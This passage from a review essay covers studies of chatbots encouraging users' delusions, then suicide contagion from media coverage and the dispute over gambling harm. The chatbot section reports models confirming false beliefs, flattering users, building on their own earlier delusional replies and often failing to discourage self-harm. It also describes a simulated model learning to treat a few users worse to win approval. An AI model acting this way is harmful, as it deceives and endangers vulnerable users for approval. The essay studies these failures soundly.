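This result weakens a common argument for the vulnerability account, that a chatbot cannot be at fault if nearly everybody uses it without trouble. Nearly everybody would also have no trouble with a chatbot that had learned to treat only a few users worse. But the experiment used simulated users and a reward that depended heavily on approval, so it does not show that any commercial chatbot does this. In April 2025, GPT-4o flattered everyone rather than a few users, which is why the public noticed within a day.

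### What users approve of in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) have since examined real users' ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They also had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that the chatbot confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information, in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude treated technical glitches and chance timing as proof of a conspiracy, with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

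The 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania, but OpenAI counted users who seemed ill, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot answered badly, including some with people who were not ill. Their figure is more useful for judging a product, though it depends on one Claude model's ratings of another's answers. Those ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

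The most relevant result for GPT-4o comes from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had written and then regretting it. Users evidently give lower ratings for harm they notice, but people tend not to notice their own delusions, so feedback from the person affected will not correct this harm.

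User ratings warrant caution because few people rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. Anthropic's training signal also seems better than raw approval. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited bad answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had a model trained to score helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness pick the best. Giving the model more answers to choose from did not change the share of harmful picks much. Training on that signal would probably not have made Claude worse in this respect, but it would not have fixed the problem either.

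Conversations also had the potential to distort beliefs, judgements or actions more often when the user appeared more vulnerable. Part of this link may be an artefact, since one model rated both vulnerability and the potential for distortion from the same transcript, and a user who describes being followed by the secret services would score high on both. If the link is real, it is consistent with either individual vulnerability or a population-level risk, because a chatbot that confirms beliefs too readily will do so most often for the people who express the strangest beliefs.

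### The feedback loop

Training on user approval explains why a chatbot starts out agreeable, but not why some conversations get steadily worse. Dohnány and colleagues proposed a feedback loop that would explain this, in which the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs. Their simulations showed that the loop can occur, but not how often it starts, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt particular characters, some of which reinforced paranoia.

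In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues tested the idea on 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had become delusional while using chatbots. Most of these people joined the study through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages as endorsing a delusion.

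The researchers then estimated how a delusional message changes the odds that later messages will be delusional too. There are four pathways, since each side can influence the other and also itself. Each pathway has a starting strength, β, and a half-life, h, so the influence left after t turns is

β × 2^(−t/h).

The strengths are in log-odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds.

| Pathway | Starting strength | Half-life in turns | Left after three turns |
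|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| User to their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 |

A delusional message from the user has a strong but very brief effect on the chatbot. A delusional reply from the chatbot has a much weaker initial effect on its own later replies, but that effect fades slowly, so the effects of successive delusional replies accumulate. Averaged over all chatbot messages, this accumulated effect was the strongest of the four influences, at 1.09, which roughly triples the odds of another delusional reply. This is plausible because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so if it has called a theory a breakthrough five times, the most consistent continuation is to call it one again.

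Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of their model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, as a strict vulnerability account would predict. This version fitted the data much worse. Delusional replies helped to predict what users wrote next, beyond what the users' own earlier messages predicted. This is better evidence than a correlation because it rests on the order of events. It is not proof, because a sleepless night or a return to a favourite topic could make both sides' messages more delusional for an hour and look like mutual influence. And because all 19 people had become delusional, the study cannot show how many others had similar conversations without harm.

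If a chatbot's earlier replies do influence its later ones, developers can address that fault without knowing anything about the user. Starting a new conversation removes the old replies, unless a memory feature carries them over. Developers could also train a model to disown what it said earlier.

### The same messages sent to different models

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), like the study by Aquilina and colleagues, tried the same user on different models. It used a 116-turn conversation between GPT-5 and a researcher playing "Lee", a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The researchers gave five models none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all of it, then sent test messages. Human raters scored the replies.

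GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave risky replies, which tended to get worse as the history grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant gave safe replies and intervened more firmly with more history. Some of the safer replies took responsibility for the chatbot's earlier mistakes, so that "Lee" would not feel betrayed by the change of tone. A long history therefore does not necessarily make a model's replies riskier. The test used the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o, released well before the flattering updates, so the fault did not begin in April 2025.

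In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month, from a man whose mild, odd experiences progress to psychosis. Claude Haiku 4.5 first treated his experiences as a mental health problem on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. Anthropic's models varied as much as models from different companies, from day 3 to never.

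A model can recognise the problem early and still respond poorly. Claude Haiku 4.5 told the man on day 3 to stop talking to it and see a professional, which Sterna and colleagues class as premature. GPT-5.1 recognised the problem but never advised him to step away from the chatbot. Many tired and anxious people must send messages like his on day 3, and few of them are becoming psychotic, so referring them all to a doctor has drawbacks too.

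In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used messages from real users instead of a fictional one. They took 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm, and had newer models reply in place of the original chatbot, which was usually GPT-4o. A language model then checked each reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, which the researchers grouped into categories.

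| Model answering | Delusion-linked behaviour | Sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | about 21% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 9.9% |

The first row is a poor baseline because the researchers picked these stretches of conversation for their harmful replies. GPT-4o itself scores much better when it answers the same messages again. That second attempt is a fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4's rate of delusion-linked behaviour is 69% lower. The older GPT-4 Turbo also did better than GPT-4o, so OpenAI's models got worse before they improved. Moore and colleagues advise against comparing companies, because the companies' models came out at different times.

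A model that seldom encourages delusions can still respond poorly to users at risk of harming themselves or others. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, seldom encouraged a delusion, but it discouraged violence or self-harm in only 5.0% of the relevant test replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Longer histories also worsened responses to suicidal thoughts. With 350 earlier messages added, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

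Together these tests are good evidence that part of the risk comes from the product, because the user stays the same and only the model changes. Developers can also change how a given model behaves. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusional language escalated much less when the researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies to a running score of how delusional the user sounded. However, every model tested in *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) responded badly to a scenario in which a user gradually plans a cult under the guise of starting a commune.

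### What a simulated user cannot show

These tests show that GPT-5.4 encourages delusions less often than GPT-4o, but none of them measured harm to users. Nobody knows whether 69% fewer replies that encourage delusions would mean 69% fewer people falling ill, or 10% fewer. If most of these users would have become psychotic anyway, better replies would change little beyond the content of their delusions.

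A script also continues regardless of what the chatbot answers. The man in the 30-day test sent 27 more messages to Claude Haiku 4.5 after it had told him to stop. A real person might have seen a doctor or opened a different chatbot that agreed with him. The real messages in DelusionEval have the same weakness because people wrote them in reply to the original chatbot. With a better model, the conversation might never have gone that far, so the test may understate that model's advantage. Sterna and colleagues also held only one conversation with each model, and a second might have gone differently by chance.

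The models themselves go out of date quickly. OpenAI now directs developers to its GPT-6 models, which none of these tests includes.

Mehta and colleagues point out that an experiment that deliberately exposed vulnerable people to a chatbot that feeds delusions would be unethical. Yet companies routinely assign different chatbot versions to real users. OpenAI did so in April 2025 when it tested the HH version, recording which answers people liked and whether they came back the next day.

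## Suicide contagion and the rules for reporting suicide

Researchers have built a fairly strong case that some news coverage of suicide leads to additional suicides. They can count the deaths, but they rarely find out which of the dead had seen the coverage. Health organisations responded to this evidence with rules for journalists and did not try to identify susceptible readers. Chatbot companies lack different data, since they know which version of the product each user had but seldom learn who later died.

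### The Werther effect

The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after prominent coverage or portrayal of a suicide. The sociologist David Phillips named it in 1974 after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero's suicide some young men reportedly imitated.

The main evidence comes from a 2020 meta-analysis in the BMJ by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*. They found 31 studies that compared suicides before and after media reports of real deaths, over periods of up to two months. Their main results use the 20 studies with a moderate risk of bias, some of which supplied more than one result.

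| What the media reported | Outcome | Studies | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | +13% | +8% to +18% |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by that method | 11 | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Suicide in general, per additional article | All suicides | 5 | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% |

A 13% rise in suicides barely changes one person's risk but can add many deaths across a country. At the world rate of 8.9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a country of 100 million would normally have about 683 in 28 days. A 13% rise would add 89, or less than one per million people. The rise would be noticeable because the 28-day total usually varies by chance by no more than about 50 either way. In a country of 10 million, the same effect would add nine deaths to 68, which could easily happen by chance.

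The 13% estimate is probably somewhat too high. Small studies that found no effect seem to be missing from the literature, and the estimate falls to 10% when the weaker studies are included. Results also varied widely. Suicides rose by 17% in studies of entertainers' deaths and by 8% in studies of other celebrities' deaths, some of whom were little-known regional politicians. None of the studies could prove causation, and two months is too short to show whether coverage causes additional deaths or only hastens deaths that would have happened anyway.

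The effect of 0.2% per article in the third row of the table could still matter. It would add up to about 10% over 50 articles, and a celebrity's death can easily produce that many. The studies behind this figure also combined all kinds of articles, so the effects of harmful and helpful ones may have cancelled out.

Suicide contagion seems to happen quickly. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) used daily figures from South Korea and found 16.4% more suicides within a day of reports on a celebrity's suicide. *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* (Shaman, Kandula and colleagues, 2024) fitted a model of contagion to American death records and calls to a national suicide helpline. The model covers the weeks after the suicides of the actor Robin Williams in 2014 and of the designer Kate Spade and the chef Anthony Bourdain in 2018. In the model, news of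 a death can raise both the rate at which suicidal people die by suicide and the rate at which other people become suicidal. After Williams's death, the first rate tripled and the second rose more than a thousandfold from a very low level. Both returned to normal within two weeks, though the number of people with suicidal thoughts stayed high for longer.

If the second result is right, coverage can cause suicidal thoughts in people who didn't have them, as well as push people who were already suicidal to act. But that result uses helpline calls as a measure of suicidal thoughts, and news reports of a celebrity's suicide often print the helpline's number. Some of the additional callers may have been no more suicidal than before. Reactions also differ between countries. Shaman and colleagues note that suicides also rose in Canada and Australia after Williams died, but not significantly in England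 and Wales.

### Newspapers and the Vienna underground

The best-known attempt to prevent suicide contagion was in Vienna. Suicides on the subway had risen sharply from 1984, and newspapers covered them dramatically. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote press guidelines and began talks with editors, who agreed to stop reporting these suicides. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) reported that subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed down for five years. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* reports 19 suicides and attempts in the first half of 1987 and 3 in the second.

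If the underlying rate had not changed, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 1,200 times. But that calculation treats the cases as independent, and if suicides trigger one another, they come in waves. The association also intervened when suicides were at a peak, so a fall was likely anyway. Sonneck and colleagues found no significant link between clusters of cases and particular press reports, which does not fit the theory well. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, a systematic review, found no test of reporting guidance at any other hotspot.

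The national figures are stronger evidence. Austria had an estimated 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines were introduced (95% interval 13 to 149), and the decrease was concentrated where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. A general improvement in Austrian life would not be expected to produce that pattern, and a national decrease makes it unlikely that people were just dying by suicide elsewhere instead of on the underground. But suicide rates were also falling in Denmark, Germany and Hungary in those years, so the guidelines may not have caused the whole decrease.

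Circulation also mattered when coverage was harmful. In October 1990, a leading Austrian tabloid gave dramatic coverage to the suicide of a well-known hotel owner. Etzersdorfer's *A Dose-Response Relationship of Imitational Suicides With Newspaper Distribution* found that regional differences in the paper's distribution accounted for nearly 40% of the variation in changes in suicides by the same method. There was no such pattern in a control period.

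### The Papageno effect

Coverage may also prevent suicides. *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues, 2010) classified 497 articles from Austria's largest newspapers in the first half of 2005, and compared suicides in the week after each article with suicides two weeks earlier. Weekly suicides rose by 0.04 per 100,000 people after the average article but fell by 0.08 after articles about people who had come through a crisis without attempting suicide. The paper named this protective effect the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who is about to kill himself when three boys remind him of another way to get what he wants.

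Articles built around expert opinion or statistics were followed by larger rises than average. So were articles that gave contact details for a support service, although that link was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for other features. A possible explanation is that newspapers added the details to their most alarming stories. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a helpline number makes a text safe.

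This was a weak test, because all 497 articles appeared in the same 26 weeks and the same deaths counted as the outcome for many of them. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also found that suicide rates changed more where an article circulated widely than where it didn't. But the areas of wide circulation generally had fewer people than the rest of the country, and weekly rates vary more by chance in small populations.

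Randomised trials have since provided better evidence about suicidal thoughts. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, pooled six trials in which 633 people with some vulnerability to suicide saw either a story of recovery or something unrelated. The stories reduced suicidal thoughts by 0.22 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.39) over follow-ups of up to four weeks. They had no clear effect on willingness to seek help, and the trials were far too small to measure deaths. The 2024 US suicide prevention strategy nonetheless acknowledges the potential of this protective effect, as Harness, Gardner and colleagues (2025) note in *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults*.

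### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

On 31 March 2017 Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl who has killed herself and left recordings that explain why. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues later examined monthly suicide rates in the United States from 2013 to 2017. Healio (2019) reported that the rate among people aged 10 to 17 was 28.9% higher in April 2017 than trend and season would predict, and the highest of any month in the five years. The rate among adults did not rise significantly. Using a forecast, Bridge and colleagues estimated 195 additional suicide deaths among young people between April and December, with a 95% interval of 168 to 222.

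That interval is too narrow. At the rate expected before the release, about 1,300 of the roughly 33 million Americans of that age would have died by suicide in those nine months. Chance alone could move that total by about 70 in either direction, so an interval of plus or minus 27 must leave out much of the uncertainty.

Romer (2020) raised a larger problem in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, arguing that the forecast had missed an acceleration in youth suicide and that Bridge and colleagues had therefore attributed that acceleration to the series. Youth suicide in the United States had been rising since 2008, and among males aged 15 to 19 it rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017 alone.

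For example, suppose a country has 100, 104, 112 and 124 suicides in four successive years, so that each increase is larger than the last by 4. If nothing new happens, the next total will be 140. A forecast that repeats the last increase gives 136, and one that assumes no change gives 124. Anyone who blames a television series for the difference will wrongly attribute 4 deaths to it using the first forecast, or 16 using the second.

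After removing the trend, Romer still found a rise among boys in April, but an equally large rise had occurred in March, before the series came out. He found no further effect in later months. The rise among girls was not statistically significant, though one would expect a story about a girl to affect girls most.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis* that they had modelled both trend and season, and that Romer had reproduced their main finding for April. They added that Netflix had aimed trailers at young people throughout March, and that boys might also identify with the heroine or with a male character who attempts suicide. They pointed out that a second team, which included people up to age 19, had found an association in both sexes.

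In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), Romer replied that the forecasting method could follow a straight trend but not a curved one. Discussion of the series on Twitter did not surge until April, and Google searches about suicide had not risen noticeably before the release. Bridge and colleagues had themselves expected girls to be affected most.

Romer's argument about timing is the stronger one, since a trailer is unlikely to be as dangerous as the whole series. But he did not show that the series was harmless. The rises in March and April could have had different causes, and his estimate for girls is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise twice as large as the one he found. He also suspects that the series helped some viewers and harmed others, which would hide both effects in the total. Weekly figures might settle part of the dispute by showing whether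 the rise in March had ended before the release.

The evidence on fiction is much thinner than the evidence on news. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* identified six studies that counted deaths, and only two met its quality standard. Both were about *13 Reasons Why*, one using American data and the other Canadian.

Netflix's defence resembled the vulnerability account. AFP's *'13 Reasons Why' linked to uptick in US adolescent suicides* (2019) quotes the company as saying that "there's no single reason people take their own lives". That is true, but it doesn't rule out the series having caused 195 deaths. *The Historical Significance of Titicut Follies in Psychiatric Treatment* reports that Netflix removed the scene of the heroine's death for every viewer later that year, after criticism from suicide prevention specialists.

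### A rule for every story

Most people who die after such coverage were probably vulnerable already. In experiments, stories of suicide do the most harm to the mood of people who have previously considered it. In one American survey, about 4% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the past year. If 4 million people in the country of 100 million had done so, and all 89 additional deaths occurred among them, the coverage would still have led to the death of only about 1 in 45,000 of them. Even a list of all 4 million would not let an editor identify the 89 who needed protection.

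Nobody could tell afterwards, either, which 89 of the 772 suicides in those 28 days the coverage accounted for, about one in nine. The effect of the coverage would be visible only in the total, because an investigator who looked at any one death would find depression, debt or a broken relationship, and would usually be right to consider it a cause.

The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention address their guidelines to everyone who reports on suicide. In the 2023 version, they ask journalists, among other things, not to describe the method, romanticise the death, put it at the top of the news or attribute it to a single cause. They also ask journalists to say where to find help and to report stories of coping. The guidelines are usually voluntary.

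Guidelines change journalism somewhat. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, media reports were 33% more likely to omit the method and 16% more likely to avoid a single-cause explanation. Adherence to most of the other recommendations did not clearly change.

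Only three of the studies, one from Austria and two from Canada, counted suicides. Their combined estimate is a 3% fall, with an interval from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. An effect of that size is plausible. If contagion causes 10% of suicides, as Shaman and colleagues assume in their model, and guidelines prevent a third of those, the total would fall by just over 3%. Scotti Requena and colleagues, some of whom carried out the original studies, conclude that guidelines are unlikely to do harm. That is a reasonable judgement about advice to leave out details, but the combined estimate doesn't establish it, because the interval includes a rise of up to 11%.

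The main reasons for the rules are the evidence that certain stories are dangerous and the ease of writing them differently. This fits Rose's view that removing a harmful exposure requires less proof than adding a protective measure.

### Looking for excess deaths from chatbots

Researchers can detect the effect of a celebrity's death because it has a date and millions of people hear about it at once. Chatbot conversations are private and take place at all hours. Chatbot use has also grown steadily for years, so any effect on suicide would look like a gradual change in the trend. Romer and Bridge could not agree on that kind of change even with a known release date.

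Chatbot updates do have dates, however. The flattering version of GPT-4o was live for about four days in April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. At the world rate, about 490 of them would have died by suicide in that time anyway. If the update had been as harmful as news of a celebrity's suicide, it would have caused about 63 more deaths. Nobody would have noticed this increase in the worldwide total, which is about 8,000 suicides in four days and can vary by 175 by chance. Among users alone, the total would vary by only about 43 by chance, so a rise of 63 would probably stand out.

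A similar analysis would therefore need death records linked to accounts. In countries with good death registers, an independent body could match the two under strict privacy rules and release only the totals for each version of the model. The analysis would also need the dates on which each user's version changed and how much that person used it. Assigning versions at random would give a clearer answer than comparing suicides before and after a change, because both groups would be followed over the same weeks and any trend in suicides would affect both. To have a good chance of detecting a 13% difference in suicides, a company would need about 11 million users in each group for a year, and ChatGPT has more than enough users for that.

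Data on helpline calls would be available sooner than death records, which typically take months to become available in the United States. But a well-designed chatbot refers suicidal users to helplines, so calls could rise because the chatbot had improved.

The available evidence starts from individual cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed news coverage of psychiatric harms linked to chatbots and found 71 articles about 36 cases, heavily skewed towards the most severe outcomes, according to ICT&Health's *Generative AI and mental health*. News reports cannot show how often these harms occur, and Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* (2026) states that there is no reliable estimate of their frequency or of whether they are increasing. The coverage also carries a risk, because a story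 that presents a chatbot as the sole cause of a suicide, or prints the last messages at length, does much of what the guidelines ask journalists to avoid.

The comparison with journalism is weakest for the chatbot's replies. Viennese newspapers could stop writing about suicides on the underground, but a chatbot cannot stop its users from raising the subject, and ending the conversation might leave someone alone during a crisis. A chatbot can also respond to what each person writes, so it might help one user through a bad night and agree with another that life is hopeless. If a new version prevented 60 deaths and caused 60 others, even perfect death records would show no change in the total. Finding the 60 deaths it caused would require comparing what the old and new versions wrote to people in crisis, as well as counting deaths.

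Some of the rules for journalists would still apply directly. A company can train a model never to describe suicide methods or romanticise suicide to any user, without predicting which users will attempt it.

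## Gambling: the problem gambler or the product

The rules for suicide reporting apply to every story, whoever may read it. Gambling regulators in many countries instead spent most of the past two decades concentrating on a minority of "problem gamblers" and let everyone else gamble largely as they pleased. Public health researchers increasingly wanted regulators to change the games. Harm from gambling is easier to measure than harm from chatbots, so the two sides have had data to argue about.

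### The Reno model

The standard statement of the older approach is *A science-based framework for responsible gambling* (2004), a position paper by Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer, better known as the Reno model. Its premise is that most people can gamble safely and enjoy it, while a minority suffer serious harm. Under the model, individuals choose whether to gamble, but they need accurate information, such as the odds, to make an informed choice. People who lose control need help either to stop or to return to moderate gambling. Gamblers, operators, health services, community groups and governments share the responsibility.

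Self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask a venue or website to turn them away, is the measure most typical of the model. *Self-exclusion* (2007) presents it as consistent with the model and as a possible route into treatment. It is a high-risk strategy, meaning one aimed at people at high risk, and it relies on them to identify themselves.

In *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)* (2017), Linda Hancock and Garry Smith argued that the model made harm the individual's responsibility and gave governments an excuse for weak regulation. The Lancet Public Health Commission on Gambling (Wardle, Reith and colleagues, 2024) accused the industry of steering research and policy towards individuals. When the journal announced the commission, Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues warned in *The Lancet Public Health Commission On Gambling* (2021) that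 a narrow focus on a few gamblers "draws attention away from industry practices and corporate behaviour", though they still wanted better treatment for those few. Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor on the commission, called for governments to treat gambling like alcohol and tobacco and to protect policy from industry influence, according to Healio's *‘Wake up and take action’ says expert probe on health risks* (2024).

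The *Lancet* commission on gambling estimated that 448 million adults worldwide have at least some risk of harm from gambling and that 80 million have a gambling disorder (University of Glasgow, *Lancet Commission*). It estimated that the disorder affects nearly 16% of adults who use online casinos or slots and about 9% of those who bet on sports (U.S. Right to Know, *Gambling industry growing worldwide health threat*). Part of that gap could be because people with a disorder seek out the fastest games.

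The model's defenders reply that their critics have misread it. They say that under the model, governments have final responsibility for protecting consumers by law, and they see it as one tactic within a public health strategy, not a rival to it. This is a fair defence of what the three psychologists wrote, but it does not answer the complaint about how governments used the model. A government can hand out leaflets and self-exclusion forms, call that responsible gambling, and leave the gambling machines unchanged. Proof of industry influence would not show that the model is wrong, either. Whether it is wrong depends partly on whether the 368 million people who are at risk but have no disorder are being harmed.

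### Half the harm among low-risk gamblers

The best-known study of this question is *Assessing gambling-related harm in Victoria* (Browne, Langham and colleagues, 2016). It sorted adults in the Australian state by their scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), nine questions on matters such as betting more than one can afford to lose. It also surveyed 4,136 people affected by gambling, using a checklist of harms from reduced savings to bankruptcy and attempted suicide.

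They turned a sample of the answers into 798 short descriptions of a person's life. Then 735 experts and members of the public judged how bad each life would be, partly by saying how much of their lifespan they would give up to avoid it. A loss of 0.13 means a year lived that way is worth 13% less than a year in full health. Multiplying the average loss by the number of people in each group gives the number of healthy years Victorians lose annually through their own gambling.

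| PGSI group | Share of adults | People | Loss per person | Healthy years lost | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (score 1–2) | 8.9% | 391,206 | 0.13 | 51,082 | 50% |
| Moderate risk (3–7) | 2.8% | 122,667 | 0.29 | 35,099 | 35% |
| Problem gamblers (8 or more) | 0.8% | 35,415 | 0.44 | 15,494 | 15% |

Problem gamblers are the worst off individually but account for less than a sixth of the total harm, which looks like a clear example of the prevention paradox. There are 11 low-risk gamblers for every problem gambler, so the low-risk group loses more in total whenever its average loss per person exceeds about 0.04.

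But an average loss of 0.13 is hard to believe. It would make low-risk gambling about as harmful as hearing loss or a moderate anxiety disorder. Experts put the loss at only 0.09. The descriptions came from a survey that recruited people because gambling had harmed them or because they had gambled often at some time in their lives, and they may well be worse off than the typical Victorian with a score of 1. Browne and colleagues were more cautious about people who scored zero. They assumed that these people suffered no harm, although 47 of the 118 in their survey reported some.

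### Fifty sneezes and one case of flu

The Australian psychologists Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, objected that the definition of harm was too broad and its threshold too low. They also criticized the checklist's yes-or-no format, which understates how often severe gamblers suffer each harm because someone who pays every bill late ticks the same box as someone who pays one bill late.

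In a later paper, *Opportunity Cost and Gambling* (2020), Delfabbro, King and Georgiou examined the ten harms that low-risk gamblers reported most often. Six were cases of spending time or money on gambling instead of something else. About 21% of low-risk gamblers had reduced savings and 20% spent less on other recreation, but only 3.2% reported more conflict in a relationship and 1.9% reported paying bills late. Anyone who goes to a football match every week also has less money for the cinema. Delfabbro and colleagues would count such items as harms only if they were at least a moderate problem and clearly due to gambling.

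Delfabbro also rejected adding small harms together. Writing for gambling regulators in IAGR's *Understanding Gambling Harm*, he likened it to comparing "50 sneezes to 1 case of the flu". His best example is a survey in Tasmania, where recreational gamblers with a PGSI score of zero averaged about 0.05 on a ten-point scale of harms. There were so many of them that their total harm exceeded that of moderate-risk and problem gamblers combined.

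Browne and Rockloff (2017), in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, replied that raters in the Victorian study had judged each person's whole situation rather than counting ticks on a checklist. The raters were free to say that the situation involved no loss at all, so trivial harms should have received trivial weights. Browne and Rockloff added that the label "low risk" is misleading because it describes people who already have a few symptoms. They also argued that health economists add up harms of different severity for hundreds of diseases, so anyone who rejects the method for gambling must reject it for those too. They admitted that stigma might have inflated the ratings of mild cases, but thought the bias would have to be very large to change their conclusion.

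### Where to set the threshold

Whether low-risk or problem gamblers make up more of the people harmed depends on which item on the checklist is counted. If 21% of Victoria's low-risk gamblers have reduced savings because of gambling, that is about 82,000 people, more than twice the number of problem gamblers in the state, so low-risk gamblers would be the larger group even if every problem gambler had reduced savings. At 3.2%, relationship conflict would affect about 12,500 low-risk gamblers, so problem gamblers would be the larger group if more than 35% of them reported it.

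*The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (2021), by Browne, Rawat and colleagues, brings together mixed results from surveys of more serious harms. In one analysis of all 72 harms on the checklist, low-risk and moderate-risk gamblers accounted for most cases of some grave harms, including job loss and domestic violence. In Finland, people with less severe control problems had most of the financial and emotional harms, but those with more severe problems had most of the harm to health and relationships. In New South Wales, where researchers asked only about moderate and severe harms, problem gamblers accounted for about half of them. *Measuring Gambling Harm* (2021), by Delfabbro and two colleagues, tried several thresholds on 554 gamblers, and the shares changed greatly with the threshold.

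The most useful evidence came from Browne's own group, which asked gamblers about their actual health rather than relying on imagined lives. In *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility*, Browne, Russell and colleagues (2022) gave a general health questionnaire to 2,603 Australian gamblers. They compared those with a PGSI score above zero with similar gamblers who scored zero, adjusting for drinking, smoking and psychiatric diagnoses. Health utility was 0.099 lower for problem gamblers and 0.051 lower for moderate-risk gamblers. The difference for low-risk gamblers, 0.005, was not distinguishable from zero.

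| How researchers measured the loss | Low risk | Moderate risk | Problem gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of described lives, 2016 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| The same, with experts' ratings only | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| Gamblers' own reported health, 2022 | 15% | 53% | 33% |
| The same, counting the low-risk loss as zero | 0% | 62% | 38% |

The new method gave smaller losses for everyone, partly because the questionnaire also covers things like physical pain that gambling seldom affects. But the loss fell to a little under a quarter of the old figure for problem gamblers, and to a twenty-sixth for low-risk gamblers. Delfabbro and King were therefore largely right about low-risk gamblers, although the new estimate is imprecise. Within its margin of error, this group's share of the total harm could be anywhere from zero to more than a third.

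Some low-risk gamblers probably suffer a little. In the same study, people who reported one or two harms on a ten-item scale had a small but significant loss of 0.020. A survey in Victoria found that 29% of low-risk gamblers reported any harm on that scale. If those 29% lose 0.020 each and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is about 0.006, close to the 0.005 that Browne and colleagues found.

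Moderate-risk gamblers emerge from the dispute as the most important group. Delfabbro himself suspects that they and problem gamblers bear the main burden, and in the 2022 estimate the two groups make up under 5% of gamblers but account for 85% of the harm. They are too many for a policy aimed only at people with a disorder to cover, but they are far from the whole population. Similarly, in Skinner and colleagues' model of young people's mental health, the best programme was the one for people who already had mild symptoms.

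### Self-exclusion, slogans and stake limits

These shares affect which measures are worth taking. If a third of problem gamblers excluded themselves and all their harm then stopped, total harm would fall by 5% on the 2016 shares and by 11% on the 2022 shares. A change to the games that cut everyone's harm by a fifth would reduce the total by more in either case. The assumption about self-exclusion is also generous, because people tend to sign up only after heavy losses, and some go on to gamble with operators outside the scheme.

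Messages reach more people but may have no effect. British bookmakers spent years displaying the slogan "When the fun stops, stop". Philip Newall and colleagues tested it in a randomised online experiment in which people could gamble with real money. Those who saw the slogan gambled no less than those who didn't.

Stake limits work on the speed at which a person can lose money. The average loss per hour is

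stake × plays per hour × the operator's margin,

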